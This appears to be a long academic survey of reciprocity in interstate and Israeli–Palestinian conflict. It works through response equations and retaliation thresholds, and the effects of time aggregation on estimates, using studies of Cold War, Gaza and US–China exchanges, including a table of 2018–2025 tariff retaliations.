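Two hypothetical states, A and B, each have an inertia of 0.3, a response of 0.4 and a constant of zero in the response equation. A commits a single hostile act worth −10.

| Period | A's score towards B | B's score towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| 3 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| All periods | −21.2 | −12.1 |

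B never returns more than 4 points in one period, but its total response of 12 points is larger than the original act. About 8 of those points would have come even if A had ignored B, because both states stay hostile for a while through inertia. The rest come from A answering B and B answering again.

When both states have the same coefficients, B's total response is the original act multiplied by:

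b ÷ [(1 − a)² − b²]

The pair in the earlier Cold War example, with an inertia of 0.7 and a response of 0.1, reached almost the same total, −12.5, but more slowly. Less than a third of its total came in the first three periods, compared with two-thirds when the response was 0.4. A researcher who compared only the response coefficients would conclude that one state retaliates four times as strongly as the other, although an attacker would eventually receive about the same amount of hostility from each.

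The exchange dies out because 0.3 and 0.4 add up to less than 1. If both responses were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the sum would be 1.1 and the two states' combined hostility would grow by 10 per cent each period. By the eighth period, each would be more hostile than A was at the start. Real states run out of weapons or settle, so the equation describes the start of such a spiral better than its end.

Hostility grows in this spiral even though each side responds with only 80 per cent of what it has just received. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Huth considered reciprocity stable when the defender doesn't raise hostilities above the level the aggressor has already reached. A defender that returns less than it receives can still exceed that level, because each response adds to the hostility left over from the previous period.

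One restrained state can stop hostility from growing. If the states differ, the exchange dies out as long as the product of their responses is smaller than the product of (1 − inertia) for each state, which is a form of Richardson's condition for arms races. If both states have an inertia of 0.3, the product of their responses must be below 0.49. If B's response is 0.8, A can therefore keep hostility from growing by holding its own response below about 0.61.

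### Thresholds for retaliation

In the response equation, a small hostile act draws a small response. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, examined whether the superpowers instead had accommodative thresholds, levels of incoming hostility below which a state is unlikely to retaliate and may keep cooperating. He used COPDAB and WEIS data on how each superpower treated all its partners from 1948 to 1978, and how the two treated each other from 1948 to 1991.

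Lebovic estimated a probit model, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and calculated the thresholds from its parameters. A simple model of this type would be:

probability of retaliation = Φ(k + h·H − p·C)

H is the hostility received and C is the cooperation that came before it. The function Φ, taken from the normal curve, turns the total in brackets into the probability of retaliation. Retaliation becomes more likely than not when that total passes zero, so the threshold is the value of H at which the total is zero. With invented values of −1.5 for k, 0.3 for h and 0.1 for p, the threshold is 5 if there has been no cooperation and 7 if C is 6. An act worth 6 points would then lead to retaliation 62 per cent of the time without earlier cooperation, and 38 per cent of the time when C is 6, even though it falls below that threshold.

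Lebovic found that both superpowers accommodated some hostility, especially from states with which they had been cooperating. The United States was much more tolerant. It accommodated acts of varying intensity from a wide range of states and tolerated Soviet hostility for long periods, though the Soviet Union did not reciprocate this tolerance. Crescenzi and colleagues add that the threshold for responding varied with the actor, the target and the situation, so neither superpower had a single threshold.

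These results may be compatible with Goldstein's finding that the United States had the stronger tendency to reciprocate, because a state can ignore many small acts and answer the rest strongly, and Goldstein's measure also includes responses to cooperation. Lebovic took his results mainly as support for the realist view that a dominant state can safely ignore minor challenges. Some of the tolerance may be only apparent, since a secret or much later response would look like accommodation in the data.

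A threshold can also make the same two states respond very differently to small and large attacks. The invented pair with an inertia of 0.3 and a response of 0.8, whose hostility grew without limit, shows this if neither state answers a score milder than −5. After an act worth −10, they retaliate for a few periods, but their scores gradually weaken, and from the seventh period neither answers the other. After an act worth −20, every later score is more severe than −5, and hostility keeps growing. A government that had seen its rival calm down after several limited clashes could therefore badly misjudge what would follow a major attack.

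Rivals can also exploit tolerance. Crescenzi and colleagues recount that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. It came 24th in the second. A rival can defect against it every other move without being punished.

Some tolerance is still useful when governments make mistakes or misread each other. In 1995 Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod repeated the tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would go wrong. A generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, did best. With more frequent errors, a "contrite" version, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating, did better. A government unsure whether an incident was deliberate therefore has a good reason not to respond in full.

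### Military threats without a military answer

Much of the behavior recorded in event data is talk, which a government can ignore with little risk. Hensel and Diehl (1994), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, studied more dangerous cases. They examined disputes since 1816 that involved a Latin American state and an immediate military threat to one side. In a large fraction of these disputes, the target responded without threatening, displaying or using force.

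Targets were less likely to respond militarily if the issue mattered little, if the other side had threatened force but not used it, or if they were much the weaker side. They were more likely to respond militarily if they had done so against the same adversary before, even if that confrontation had gone badly. This resembles inertia, but from one dispute to the next instead of from month to month. A civil war at home also made a military response more likely, while a shared border or a second dispute abroad had no significant effect.

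Responding with force slightly improved the target's chances in the dispute. But targets that did not use force were less likely to face the same adversary again, and when they did, it was after a longer interval. Restraint may not fully explain this, because unimportant issues drew fewer military responses and may also have been less likely to cause another dispute. Partell (1996), in *Escalation at the outset*, found that the target's response helps to predict whether a militarised dispute becomes a war.

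Hensel and Diehl's finding concerns how often states refrain from answering force with force, not how often they do nothing. A target that did not respond militarily may still have responded harshly, for example by expelling diplomats or closing its ports, and event data would record those actions as hostile.

Beardsley and colleagues found that states were more reluctant to answer violence with violence when their opponent faced a grave threat. They had expected high stakes to have a different effect, and they call this finding speculative. In 36 of the crises they studied, the sides used violence at all three opening moves even though they perceived little threat. Recent cases include the border incidents between Syria and Turkey in 2012 and the firing between India and Pakistan in 2014. Many of these crises were territorial disputes in which both sides expected the fighting to stay near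 the border.

This seems to contradict Hensel and Diehl, who found fewer military responses when less was at stake. But they measured stakes by the importance of the disputed issue, while Beardsley and colleagues considered how grave a threat the opponent faced. A strip of border land can matter greatly to two governments without endangering either. Together, the findings suggest that a military response becomes more likely once an attacker uses force, but less likely if responding could start a fight for survival. If so, the response need not grow in proportion to the severity of the attack, and might even shrink as attacks become more severe.

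### What counts as an answer

The estimated size of a response also depends on what researchers accept as a response. Suppose B's latest score towards A is −4, up from −8 the period before, and A's latest score towards B is −2. Patchen and Bogumil's three models of reciprocity can disagree about what A should do next:

- **Simple reciprocity:** A acts with hostility, because B's latest behaviour was hostile.
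- **Trend reciprocity:** A becomes friendlier, because B has become friendlier.
- **Comparative reciprocity:** A becomes more hostile, because B still treats A worse than A treats B.

When Patchen and Bogumil applied the models to US–Soviet relations, the models seldom gave the same result for a particular year. A researcher using one model could therefore count a year as reciprocal when a researcher using another would not.

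The comparative model also has a different implication for how long hostility lasts. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in A(t) = q·[B(t−1) − A(t−1)]

This matches the equation for slow adjustment when a state's normal score equals its rival's, so one hostile act leaves both states more hostile until something else changes their relations.

Patchen and Bogumil concluded that reciprocity was not robust in US–Soviet relations and that it occurred most often when tension was high. If this holds elsewhere, a coefficient averaged over quiet and tense years will understate how strongly a state responds in a crisis. However, Goldstein and Freeman found that stable reciprocity broke down around major wars, so the evidence is mixed.

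Patchen and Bogumil (1997) later found in *Comparative Reciprocity during the Cold War* that the comparative model often applied to both cooperative and hostile acts. It seemed most likely to apply when a state wanted to stabilise the relationship or had recently departed from its usual behaviour. It was also more likely to apply when matching the rival meant moving further from that usual behaviour, so a return to normal can't explain the whole pattern.

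In a 1986 study, Dixon examined where to look for a state's reply. Jan Triska and David Finley had argued that a state must answer a challenge on the same dimension, for example by meeting a military move with a military one. Dean Pruitt's model of issue linkage allowed a reply in any area. Dixon compared the two views using COPDAB data and two-stage least squares, which helps when two states influence each other in the same period. The method first predicts one state's behaviour from other information, then uses only the predicted part to explain the other state's behaviour. This makes the researcher less likely to mistake a state's influence for its reply.

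Linkage, which Dixon found mainly in American responses to military and cultural acts, can make a strong response look weak. If a state answers a military act scored at −10 with a military act of −2, an economic act of −3 and a diplomatic act of −1, its response is 0.2 times the original act when only the military answer is counted, but 0.6 times when all three are.

Comparing sizes across data sets is also risky. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) reports that a pair's yearly score on the Goldstein scale was lower in years with a documented conflict, by 1.467 points in the study's own database, 0.475 in ICEWS and 0.120 in GDELT. The drop in GDELT is probably so small because GDELT also records a lot of routine business, with a median of 288.5 events for a pair in a year with a documented event, compared with three in the study's own database. If a data set shrinks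 both states' scores by the same factor, the response coefficient stays the same because it is a ratio. However, an act that exceeds a threshold of 5 points in one data set might fall well below it in another.

### Measuring the answer to a severe act

Severe acts are rare, so a single coefficient mostly reflects how states answer milder ones. Applying a response of 0.1 to a military attack worth −10 gives −1 in the next month, but nothing guarantees that a state answers an air raid in the same proportion as a critical speech. A better equation would estimate the two separately:

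A(t) = c + a·A(t−1) + b₁·M(t−1) + b₂·S(t−1) + e(t)

M is B's mild hostility and S is its severe hostility. If b₂ were much larger than b₁, evidence from everyday disputes would understate the danger of a major attack.

It is hard to find enough cases to estimate b₂. If responses to similar attacks typically varied by 5 points around their average, researchers would need about 100 attacks to estimate that average to within 1 point. Few pairs of states have had that many. Pooling attacks from many pairs solves the problem only if those pairs respond alike, but Lebovic's thresholds differed even between two superpowers.

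Goldstein's scale also cannot show whether a larger attack draws a larger response, because it scores a military attack −10 whether it kills one person or a thousand. To test this, researchers would need to measure attacks and responses in deaths, damage or the number of weapons fired, and include attacks that drew no response. They would also need to follow each case long enough to catch delayed responses, and look for responses in other areas of policy or against the attacker's allies. Long exchanges of fire, such as those around Gaza, provide enough attacks to estimate how the size of the response varies with the size of the attack.

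## How fast the response comes: evidence from Israeli–Palestinian attack records

A government considering a hostile act needs to know how soon its rival will respond, as well as how strongly. Weekly and monthly scores are a poor guide to speed. If the rival responds within the same period, both scores fall together and the response looks like a coincidence. A rival that waits several periods seems not to have responded at all.

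Monthly data can also distort how quickly a response came. On 28 January 2024 a drone attack in Jordan killed three American soldiers, and Joe Biden, whom Klinenberg and colleagues quote, promised to respond at a time of his own choosing. US air strikes followed on 2 February. In monthly data, the response appears one month after the attack. Had the attack come on 10 January, the same five-day wait would have put both events in the same month.

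To measure the speed of a response directly, researchers need to know when each attack happened, and some of the most precise records come from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In these records, Israel, a state with a regular army and air force, faces armed groups that don't always act together. The findings are therefore better evidence about methods than about how quickly one government would answer another.

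### Which side retaliates?

*The Cycle of Violence* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2008) counted the Israelis and Palestinians killed each day between September 2000 and January 2005, during the Second Intifada. It used a vector autoregression (VAR) with 14 daily lags, a lag length that became the standard for later studies. Palestinian violence helped predict Israeli violence, but not the other way round. Only Israel seemed to retaliate, so there was no predictable cycle of tit-for-tat. Jaeger and Paserman (2009) also found that Palestinian deaths rose in the short run after a fatal suicide attack.

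*Jaeger research considers cycle of violence* (2005), William & Mary's summary of an early draft, reports one policy implication of this result, that fewer people on both sides might die if Palestinians reduced their attacks. By the same reasoning, Israeli restraint would do little to reduce Palestinian violence.

Jaeger and Paserman reported that their result held with different lags and when they grouped deaths into longer periods. But the data count deaths by day, so these checks could not detect responses that came within a day.

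Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010), in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, confirmed that Israel retaliated but found that Palestinians did too. After Israel killed Palestinians, militants fired more rockets and were more likely to kill Israelis, although the number of Israelis killed did not rise detectably. The study also used VAR, but extended the period to 2008 and counted Qassam rockets, which often killed nobody, as well as deaths. The best number of lags varied with the type of act. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the data covered the deaths of 4,874 Palestinians and 1,062 Israelis.

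Golan and Rosenblatt (2011) criticised this analysis in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. They showed that the results could depend on whether a researcher picks one number of lags for all the equations or a separate number for each. They also warned that the simulated responses in this kind of study can be misleading.

The dispute also concerned changes in the general level of violence, which can look like retaliation because both sides' attacks rise and fall together. In *Reply to Golan et al*, Haushofer and colleagues answered that they had allowed for a different average level of violence in each year. They chose years rather than political events because any choice of events would have been arbitrary. This accounts for differences between years, but not for a change partway through a year, such as Hamas's seizure of Gaza in June 2007.

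The choice of which acts to count probably explains most of the disagreement. *Deterrence Through Response Curves* (Berman, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a count of deaths can leave out. Between June 2007 and December 2018, militants in Gaza attacked Israel on 1,396 days and fired more than 17,000 rockets and mortars. These attacks killed 38 Israelis, so a record of deaths would show Palestinian violence on 38 days at most. Death counts missed less during the Second Intifada, when Palestinian attacks killed many more Israelis, but they still left out any reprisal that killed nobody.

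The result also depends on the form of the equation. According to Berman and colleagues, Muhammad Asali, Aamer Abu-Qarn and Michael Beenstock revisited Jaeger and Paserman's analysis in a 2017 article, using equations that allowed for nonlinear responses, and concluded that both sides had been reacting. Counting rockets doesn't always produce evidence that both sides react. When Klinenberg and colleagues applied a daily VAR with 14 lags to Gaza data that included rockets and mortars, they again found that Palestinian attacks helped to predict Israeli ones, but not the reverse.

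Palestinian violence may also look random because some reprisals took too long to prepare. A suicide attack from the West Bank could take weeks to plan, while a rocket crew in Gaza could fire within hours. If a reprisal came after three weeks in one case and five in another, an equation with 14 daily lags would miss both.

### A day of attacks in Gaza

Berman and colleagues used daily reports from United Nations security staff, which give the time of each attack to within five minutes. On 19 November 2010, for example, Gazan militants fired mortars at southern Israel at 12:30 and 13:50. Israeli aircraft fired four missiles at targets in Gaza between 15:15 and 15:40. Militants fired another mortar at 19:25, and the Israeli air force attacked again at 23:30.

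In daily data, this exchange becomes one violent day for each side. When an equation is used to predict each day's attacks from those of earlier days, none of the four moves counts as a response to another. But if militants had replied an hour after the last air strike, their attack would have fallen on the next day and counted as a response.

Berman and colleagues therefore grouped the attacks by sequence instead of by date. An action is a run of attacks by one side without an attack by the other, so the two mortar attacks before the air strikes form one action. An episode is a series of actions that ends when neither side attacks for 48 hours.

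Berman and colleagues based the 48-hour rule partly on attacks that each side had described as retaliation on social media. At least 95 per cent of 305 such Israeli air strikes, and 22 of 26 Palestinian rocket attacks, came within two days of the provocation. These figures may make both sides look faster than they were, because an attack is easier to present as retaliation when the provocation is recent. However, the main results were similar when they required a week of calm to end an episode.

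The data run from June 2007 to December 2017 but exclude three major Israeli operations, in 2008–09, 2012 and 2014. The remaining violence falls into 1,168 episodes. Half lasted less than five hours, and on average about eight days of calm passed before the next one.

The published shares imply that Israel did not respond in about a third of the episodes that Gazan militants started, and that militants did not respond in about 55 per cent of those that Israel started. These figures depend on how researchers link attacks in different parts of Gaza. If an attack anywhere in Gaza can count as a response to any earlier one, the figures fall to about 14 per cent for Israel and 44 per cent for the militants.

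### Why the violence shrinks but does not stop

A response curve gives the size of one side's answer for each size of attack it receives. Because each side sometimes holds its fire, Berman and colleagues estimated an average response:

expected answer = probability of answering × average size of an answer

Each attack is scored by the harm its weapons usually caused, counting five injuries as one death. An air strike scores 0.217 and a rocket 0.013. A rocket that lands in a field therefore still counts as an attack, though a record of deaths would leave it out.

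Their simplest estimates give these curves:

damage to Gaza = 0.1065 + 5.42·I − 12.4·I²

damage to Israel = 0.0096 + 0.028·G − 0.005·G²

I is the damage to Israel from the last Gazan action, and G is the damage to Gaza from the last Israeli one. Both sides answer larger attacks with larger attacks over most of the range of damage, but because the squared terms are negative, each extra unit of damage increases the response by less than the one before.

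The table follows the average exchange after an Israeli attack with a score of 2.

| Action | Damage caused |
|---|---|
| Israeli attack | 2.00 |
| Gazan answer | 0.046 |
| Israeli answer | 0.33 |
| Gazan answer | 0.018 |
| Israeli answer | 0.20 |
| Gazan answer | 0.015 |
| Israeli answer | 0.19 |

The violence shrinks because each full cycle of retaliation adds only a fraction of the damage that started it. Each extra unit of damage to Gaza adds about 0.028 units to the damage militants do in return, and Israel's response to that adds at most 0.15 units (5.42 × 0.028). This meets the previous section's condition for a fading exchange, leaving out inertia.

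Both curves start above zero because each side sometimes attacks even after a period of calm. The exchange in the table therefore doesn't fall to zero but settles at about 0.18 for each Israeli action and 0.015 for each Gazan one. Berman and colleagues' preferred version gives 0.15 and 0.015. These levels are averages over many attacks and pauses. A single episode ends whenever both sides hold their fire for 48 hours, but another soon begins.

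Abrahams, Berman and colleagues (2018), in *Not a Cycle of Violence*, used Gaza records from 2007 to 2014 to argue that repeated retaliation was not the main force behind the conflict. The response curves support this, since they suggest that violence would continue at a low level even if each side ignored the other's latest actions. But some of the attacks that seem unprovoked may have been late reprisals that the 48-hour rule did not link to their cause, or responses to events outside the data, such as an arrest in the West Bank.

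Berman and colleagues also found that Israel responded mainly to the most recent attack, while Gazan militants responded about as strongly to the second most recent Israeli attack as to the most recent one. A quick response may therefore be only part of the full response.

The curves are also a poor guide to the largest attacks. Berman and colleagues left out the three Israeli operations because they considered them planned campaigns rather than responses to particular attacks. If any of these operations was partly a response to earlier rocket fire, the data omit the strongest Israeli responses. The low-level pattern ended with Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 and the war that followed, neither of which these curves would have predicted.

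### Missile defence

Israel introduced its Iron Dome missile defence system in 2011. If rockets are less likely to get through, militants gain less from firing them, so they might answer each Israeli attack with fewer rockets. Berman and colleagues call this deterrence by resilience.

In their April 2024 version, Berman and colleagues found no such change. They found instead that Gazan militants responded less strongly after each of the three major operations, and the change was statistically significant after the second and third. They suggested that the operations had destroyed weapons and so made further attacks harder. In a later version, however, they report that missile defence did make the Gazan response less aggressive.

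The reversal shows that the answer depends on details of the analysis, so neither result is a firm basis for policy. Iron Dome's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years, including the 2012 operation, which came only about a year and a half after the system entered service.

### How fixed periods distort a response

Klinenberg and colleagues examined how much temporal aggregation can mislead. In their simplest example, two sides, A and B, take six actions over ten days. B answers A's first action after a gap and A's second the next day. The table below follows their sequence, but the amounts of damage and the date of the sixth action are invented. Each side answers the other's last action with half as much damage, so the true response is 0.5.

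| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage by A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage by B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A's first action lasts two days and causes 16 points of damage in total. B waits, then responds with 8 points. The responses after that cause 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 points.

Suppose a researcher has only the daily totals and uses a simple regression to predict the damage B does from the damage A did the day before. The coefficient is −0.17. Because the scores measure damage, the negative sign means that B seems to grow milder after an attack, although it retaliates every time. The coefficient is +0.41 using A's damage from two days earlier and +0.39 using A's damage from three days earlier.

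Longer periods cause a different error. If the researcher sums the days into two five-day blocks, A causes 16 points of damage in the first block and 5 in the second, while B causes 8 and 2.5. B's answers fall in the same block as A's attacks, but a lagged equation would compare B's 2.5 in the second block with A's 16 in the first. The response would appear to be 0.16 instead of 0.5.

Ten days are too few for a real estimate, but more data doesn't solve the problem. Klinenberg and colleagues simulated long conflicts in which each side responds only to the last action, with an average wait of one day, and then fitted a VAR with five daily lags. In two cases, the true response was 0.1. The first three estimates were too large in one, and every estimate was too small in the other. In a third case, the true response was −0.1 but every estimate was positive.

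The last result arises because the estimate doesn't separate whether B responds from how strongly it responds. Suppose B answers an attack of 10 points with 4 and an attack of 20 points with 3. B responds more mildly to the harsher attack, so its true response is negative. But B does nothing when it has no attack to answer, so in daily data it is more violent after an attack than after a quiet day, and the coefficient comes out positive.

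Slow responses can also make it look as if each side is reacting to a long history of actions. In other simulations, Klinenberg and colleagues used a standard statistical rule to choose the number of daily lags. The rule selected one lag when the sides waited half a day on average, and between seven and eight when they waited a week, although both sides still responded only to the last action.

### What happened in the Gaza data

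Klinenberg and colleagues then looked for the same problem in the Gaza records for 2007–17. Their daily VAR suggests that Israel's response to a single attack lasts for about a month, but episodes of violence lasted only 0.4 days on average before at least one day of calm. They give conflicting figures for the usual wait for a response, 40 to 50 minutes and about 16 hours, but both are under a day.

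To see whether daily totals could explain the difference, they estimated each side's response to the last action and used the results to simulate daily data. In the simulated data, too, the Israeli response seemed to last much longer than it really did. The main cause was actions lasting more than a day, which made up 16 per cent of Israeli actions and 11 per cent of Gazan ones. If an operation lasts three days, a daily equation may treat the second and third days as new responses. Variation in how long each side waited mattered much less.

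The simulation accounts for only part of the month-long response. Klinenberg and colleagues note that the simulated Israeli response was statistically significant in more than 5 per cent of runs on each of the 25 days they followed. But about 5 per cent of runs would be significant by chance with no response, so this is weak evidence of an effect in the later days.

Another problem with the comparison to the real data is that the daily VAR includes the three major operations, while the estimates based on single actions leave them out. The VAR uses 3,822 days, which is every day in the period except the first 14. The 2014 operation alone lasted 76 days, as Berman and colleagues date it. Including it will make the daily equation show long-lasting violence, whatever happens in ordinary exchanges.

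The estimates for single actions also differ on the Palestinian response. Klinenberg and colleagues fitted a straight line and found no clear sign that Gazan militants answered larger attacks with larger ones. Berman and colleagues fitted a curve and found that they did. The choice of a line or a curve may explain the difference, because if the response rises quickly at first and then levels off, a few very large attacks can make a straight line look almost flat. Klinenberg and colleagues also gave injuries more weight. The answer therefore depends on the equation and the measure of damage, even when the exact time of every attack is known.

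### What this means for weekly and monthly studies

When weekly or monthly data show no lagged response, that is only weak evidence that a state did not respond. For example, Schneider and colleagues found a lagged response in monthly Soviet scores only under Reagan, but the Soviet Union may also have responded under other presidents.

The method may also partly explain why Goldstein found strong inertia and weak response. If a state's campaign runs over several months, an equation will count its later months as inertia, even if each new step answers something the rival did. If the rival answers within the same month, a lagged estimate will understate the response.

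A negative coefficient needs even more care, because it can make a side that always retaliates seem to give way, as in the ten-day example. Goldstein and Pevehouse used weekly scores to find that Serb forces treated Bosnia better after NATO pressure, though some of the threats and responses came only days apart. Their finding may still be right, but the order of individual threats, attacks and withdrawals would be better evidence than the coefficient.

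Frank and colleagues counted what followed each event over one, three and seven days, so the seven-day count includes a response whether it comes after one day or five. But a same-day response could still be hard to tell from the act that caused it, and a second provocation within the week could be the real cause of the response.

These errors bias the older estimates in different directions, so researchers can't correct them by making every response larger or faster. They could instead return to the original dated records and arrange the events into alternating actions, as Berman and colleagues did for Gaza. Deciding when an exchange had ended would be difficult. Two days of quiet may be enough for rocket fire, but a foreign ministry can take weeks to answer a sanction, and by then it may also be responding to several other grievances.

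## Whether both sides respond alike: US–Soviet and US–Chinese evidence

Researchers disagree about whether Israelis and Palestinians both retaliate, and they have similar disagreements about the great powers. Responses can differ in three ways. One state may react more strongly than the other, either may return hostility more fully than cooperation, and a weaker state may respond differently from a stronger one, for example by giving way where an equal would retaliate.

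To compare answers to hostility with answers to cooperation, the response equation needs a separate coefficient for each:

A(t) = c + a·A(t−1) + b₁·H(t−1) + b₂·C(t−1) + e(t)

H is B's hostility, scored below zero, and C is B's cooperation. If b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is 0.1, A returns half of B's hostility in the next period but only a tenth of its cooperation. Comparing these coefficients with those in B's equation shows which state reacts more. The effect of power is harder to isolate, because researchers need either many pairs of states or one pair whose balance of power changes. The United States and China are a pair whose balance has shifted, since China's economy rose from sixth-largest in the world in 2001 to second-largest in 2016.

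### The superpowers

Studies of the Cold War differ on which superpower reacted more. Goldstein found that the United States had the stronger tendency to reciprocate, but Lebovic found that it also left more hostility unanswered.

The evidence on hostility and cooperation is more consistent. In Ward's 1982 study, past conflict influenced the superpowers for longer than past cooperation did, and the states in Leng's crises returned coercion more strongly than cooperation. Persistence and strength of response are different asymmetries, but either can make a state return more hostility than cooperation overall. Suppose a state answers any act worth 10 points, hostile or friendly, with 2 points in the next month. A researcher who looked only at that month would find no difference. But if the state's inertia is 0.8 for hostility and 0.4 for cooperation, its hostile response eventually adds up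 to 10 points and its friendly response to only 3.3, even if the rival does nothing more.

### The United States and China since the Cold War

Some studies of US–Chinese relations after the Cold War compare how the two states behaved, not how they responded to each other. In a 2002 study, Li scored events that the *People's Daily* had reported from 1993 to 2000 and found that cooperation prevailed and that the two sides' behaviour was generally at the same level. Equal levels do not imply equal responses, because the levels would also have matched if China had copied every change in US behaviour while the United States ignored China. Yan Xuetong's team at Tsinghua University also built monthly scores for US–Chinese relations, but these combine both countries' acts in one number, so they cannot show any asymmetry between them.

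Yuan, Song and colleagues (2020), in *The cooperative and conflictual interactions between the United States, Russia, and China*, came closer to testing for one. They used monthly GDELT scores from 1992 to 2016, with cooperation and hostility kept separate in each direction, giving 12 series for the three countries. They fitted a VAR with a one-month lag separately to the 117 months up to September 2001 and the 183 months after. The table shows the p-values that bear most directly on reciprocity. A low value means one state's earlier behaviour helped predict the other's.

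| Earlier behaviour | Later behaviour | 1992–2001 | 2001–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cooperation | Chinese cooperation | .038 | .767 |
| Chinese cooperation | US cooperation | .649 | .572 |
| US hostility | Chinese hostility | .149 | .010 |
| Chinese hostility | US hostility | .042 | .269 |
| US hostility | Russian hostility | .332 | .003 |
| Russian hostility | US hostility | .511 | .787 |

In the 1990s, Chinese cooperation seemed to follow US cooperation, while US hostility seemed to follow Chinese hostility. After 2001, both China and Russia seemed to react to US hostility, but the United States did not seem to react to theirs. Neither the United States nor China seemed to respond to the other's cooperation in this later period.

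These p-values don't show how large a response was or whether it was in kind, and they don't test whether China reacted more than the United States. After 2001, the p-value was .010 for China's response to hostility and .269 for the US response. If the two estimates had the same sign, were equally precise and had independent errors, the difference between them would have a p-value of about .3, so it could easily be due to chance. The later period is also more than five years longer than the earlier one, which makes any response easier to detect.

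Yuan and colleagues also conclude that hostility and cooperation affect each other. Over the two periods, hostile behaviour helped to predict nine of the 12 cooperative series, and cooperative behaviour helped to predict seven of the 12 hostile ones. However, they tested six possible predictors for each series and counted results up to the 20 per cent significance level. If the six tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result for about 74 per cent of series, or about nine out of 12. The full set of tests does contain more than noise, since about 30 of the 264 were significant at the usual 5 per cent level and chance would produce about 13.

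The evidence that third powers influence relations between two states depends less on one method. Yuan and colleagues found that Russian behaviour helped predict US–Chinese cooperation in both periods. They also report that Pang and Liu, in a 2019 study using a VAR with weekly averages instead of monthly totals, found that Russia significantly influenced US–Chinese relations. The United States affected Russian–Chinese relations in both periods, but China had only a limited effect on US–Russian relations.

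Many of the same researchers had earlier studied how long US attitudes towards China lasted. In *近40年中美地缘政治关系波动及背景解析* (a study of fluctuations in US–Chinese relations over 40 years), Shen, Yuan and colleagues applied adaptive fractal analysis to GDELT data from 1979 onwards. This method measures the time span over which rises tend to follow rises and falls tend to follow falls. They found that US attitudes persisted on a scale of about four years, mainly because of hostility. This resembles Ward's result for the superpowers. But a presidential term also lasts four years, so the persistence may come from changes of administration rather than a long memory of what China did.

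### China's behaviour after 2017

Power transition theory predicts that a rising state will become more hostile once it approaches the strength of the leading one. Its supporters usually put the danger point at 80 per cent of the leading state's power. In the conference draft *Testing Power Transition Theory Using Time Series Trends*, Plithides and Tsai (2022) used an average of two measures of national income to calculate that China passed this point in 2017. They looked for a change in 26,564 Chinese actions towards the United States that ICEWS recorded between January 1994 and January 2022.

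They averaged the scores for each week, then searched for the dates at which splitting the series in two would most improve the fit of a straight line. They found a break in August 2017, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from late 2016 to the start of 2018. After that, Chinese behaviour became steadily more hostile. An earlier break, in 2002, was much less certain, with an interval from 1998 to 2005.

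Plithides and Tsai also tested for what they call momentum, which is close to inertia. Their model is the basic response equation plus some terms for past errors, applied to China's weekly behaviour. Before the break, the inertia coefficient was indistinguishable from zero, so one week's Chinese behaviour hardly helped to predict the next week's. After the break, it was clearly above zero. This change could reflect a settled Chinese policy or a long run of US acts and Chinese answers. A version of the model that used changes in the scores instead of their levels contradicted the result, but Plithides and Tsai dismissed that version as an outlier.

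The study offers little evidence on symmetry, because it treats US behaviour only as a background control. China may have become more hostile in August 2017 because it had grown stronger, because the United States had become more hostile, or both. In the same week as the break, Donald Trump ordered US trade officials to consider investigating China's treatment of American intellectual property, the first step towards the tariffs of 2018. Chinese behaviour towards Taiwan and Australia also changed in 2017, which suggests that not all of the shift was specific to the United States.

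Average scores can also be misleading. By this measure, China treated Taiwan better after 2017, which Plithides and Tsai admit conflicts with press reports and most scholars' views.

### What officials count as a reaction

Governments themselves may disagree about who is reacting to whom. In *US-China Signaling, Action-Reaction Dynamics, and Taiwan*, Scobell, Shao and colleagues (2022) asked policymakers and analysts in both countries about a timeline of events concerning Taiwan from 20 January to 31 March 2021, the first ten weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. An American team interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States, and a Chinese team interviewed a similar number in China.

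Most of the Americans saw little sign of an action-reaction cycle. They thought US acts followed from long-term policy and that China was "more reactive". They described some exchanges as "dueling statements", in which each government answered the other in public without changing what it did. They also thought China might be reading signals into routine events. For example, the US Navy had planned an aircraft carrier group's voyage long before it appeared on the timeline on 23 January.

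The Chinese interviewees paid close attention to new expressions in US statements. Several pointed to a State Department release of 23 January that called the US commitment to Taiwan "rock solid". They thought this was the first use of the phrase, but US officials had already used it on 20 January. By the end of March, most of the Chinese interviewees thought Biden's policy was more hostile than they had expected.

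The interviews can't establish which state was more reactive, because they involved small groups of people judging their own governments as well as a rival. But they show a problem for event data. An analyst could count the carrier's voyage as a response to an earlier Chinese act when it was routine, and a Chinese official might respond to the voyage as if it were a provocation.

### Tariffs and export controls

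Trade measures are easier to interpret. Governments announce them with a date and an amount, and often name the act they are answering. The table shows some of the main exchanges between the United States and China.

| US act | Chinese answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2018: proposes 25% tariffs on about $50 billion of goods | Proposes 25% on about $50 billion | 1 day |
| 6 July 2018: imposes 25% on $34 billion | Imposes 25% on $34 billion | Same day |
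| 24 September 2018: imposes 10% on $200 billion | Imposes 5–10% on $60 billion | Same day |
| 10 May 2019: raises the rate on the $200 billion to 25% | Announces rates of up to 25% on the $60 billion | 3 days |
| 4 February 2025: imposes 10% on all Chinese goods | Announces 10–15% on selected goods and export controls on five metals | Same day |
| 2 April 2025: announces a further 34% on all goods | Announces 34% on all goods and export controls on seven rare earths | 2 days |
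| 8 April 2025: raises the 34% to 84% | Raises its 34% to 84% | 1 day |
| 9 April 2025: raises the 84% to 125% | Raises its 84% to 125% | 2 days |

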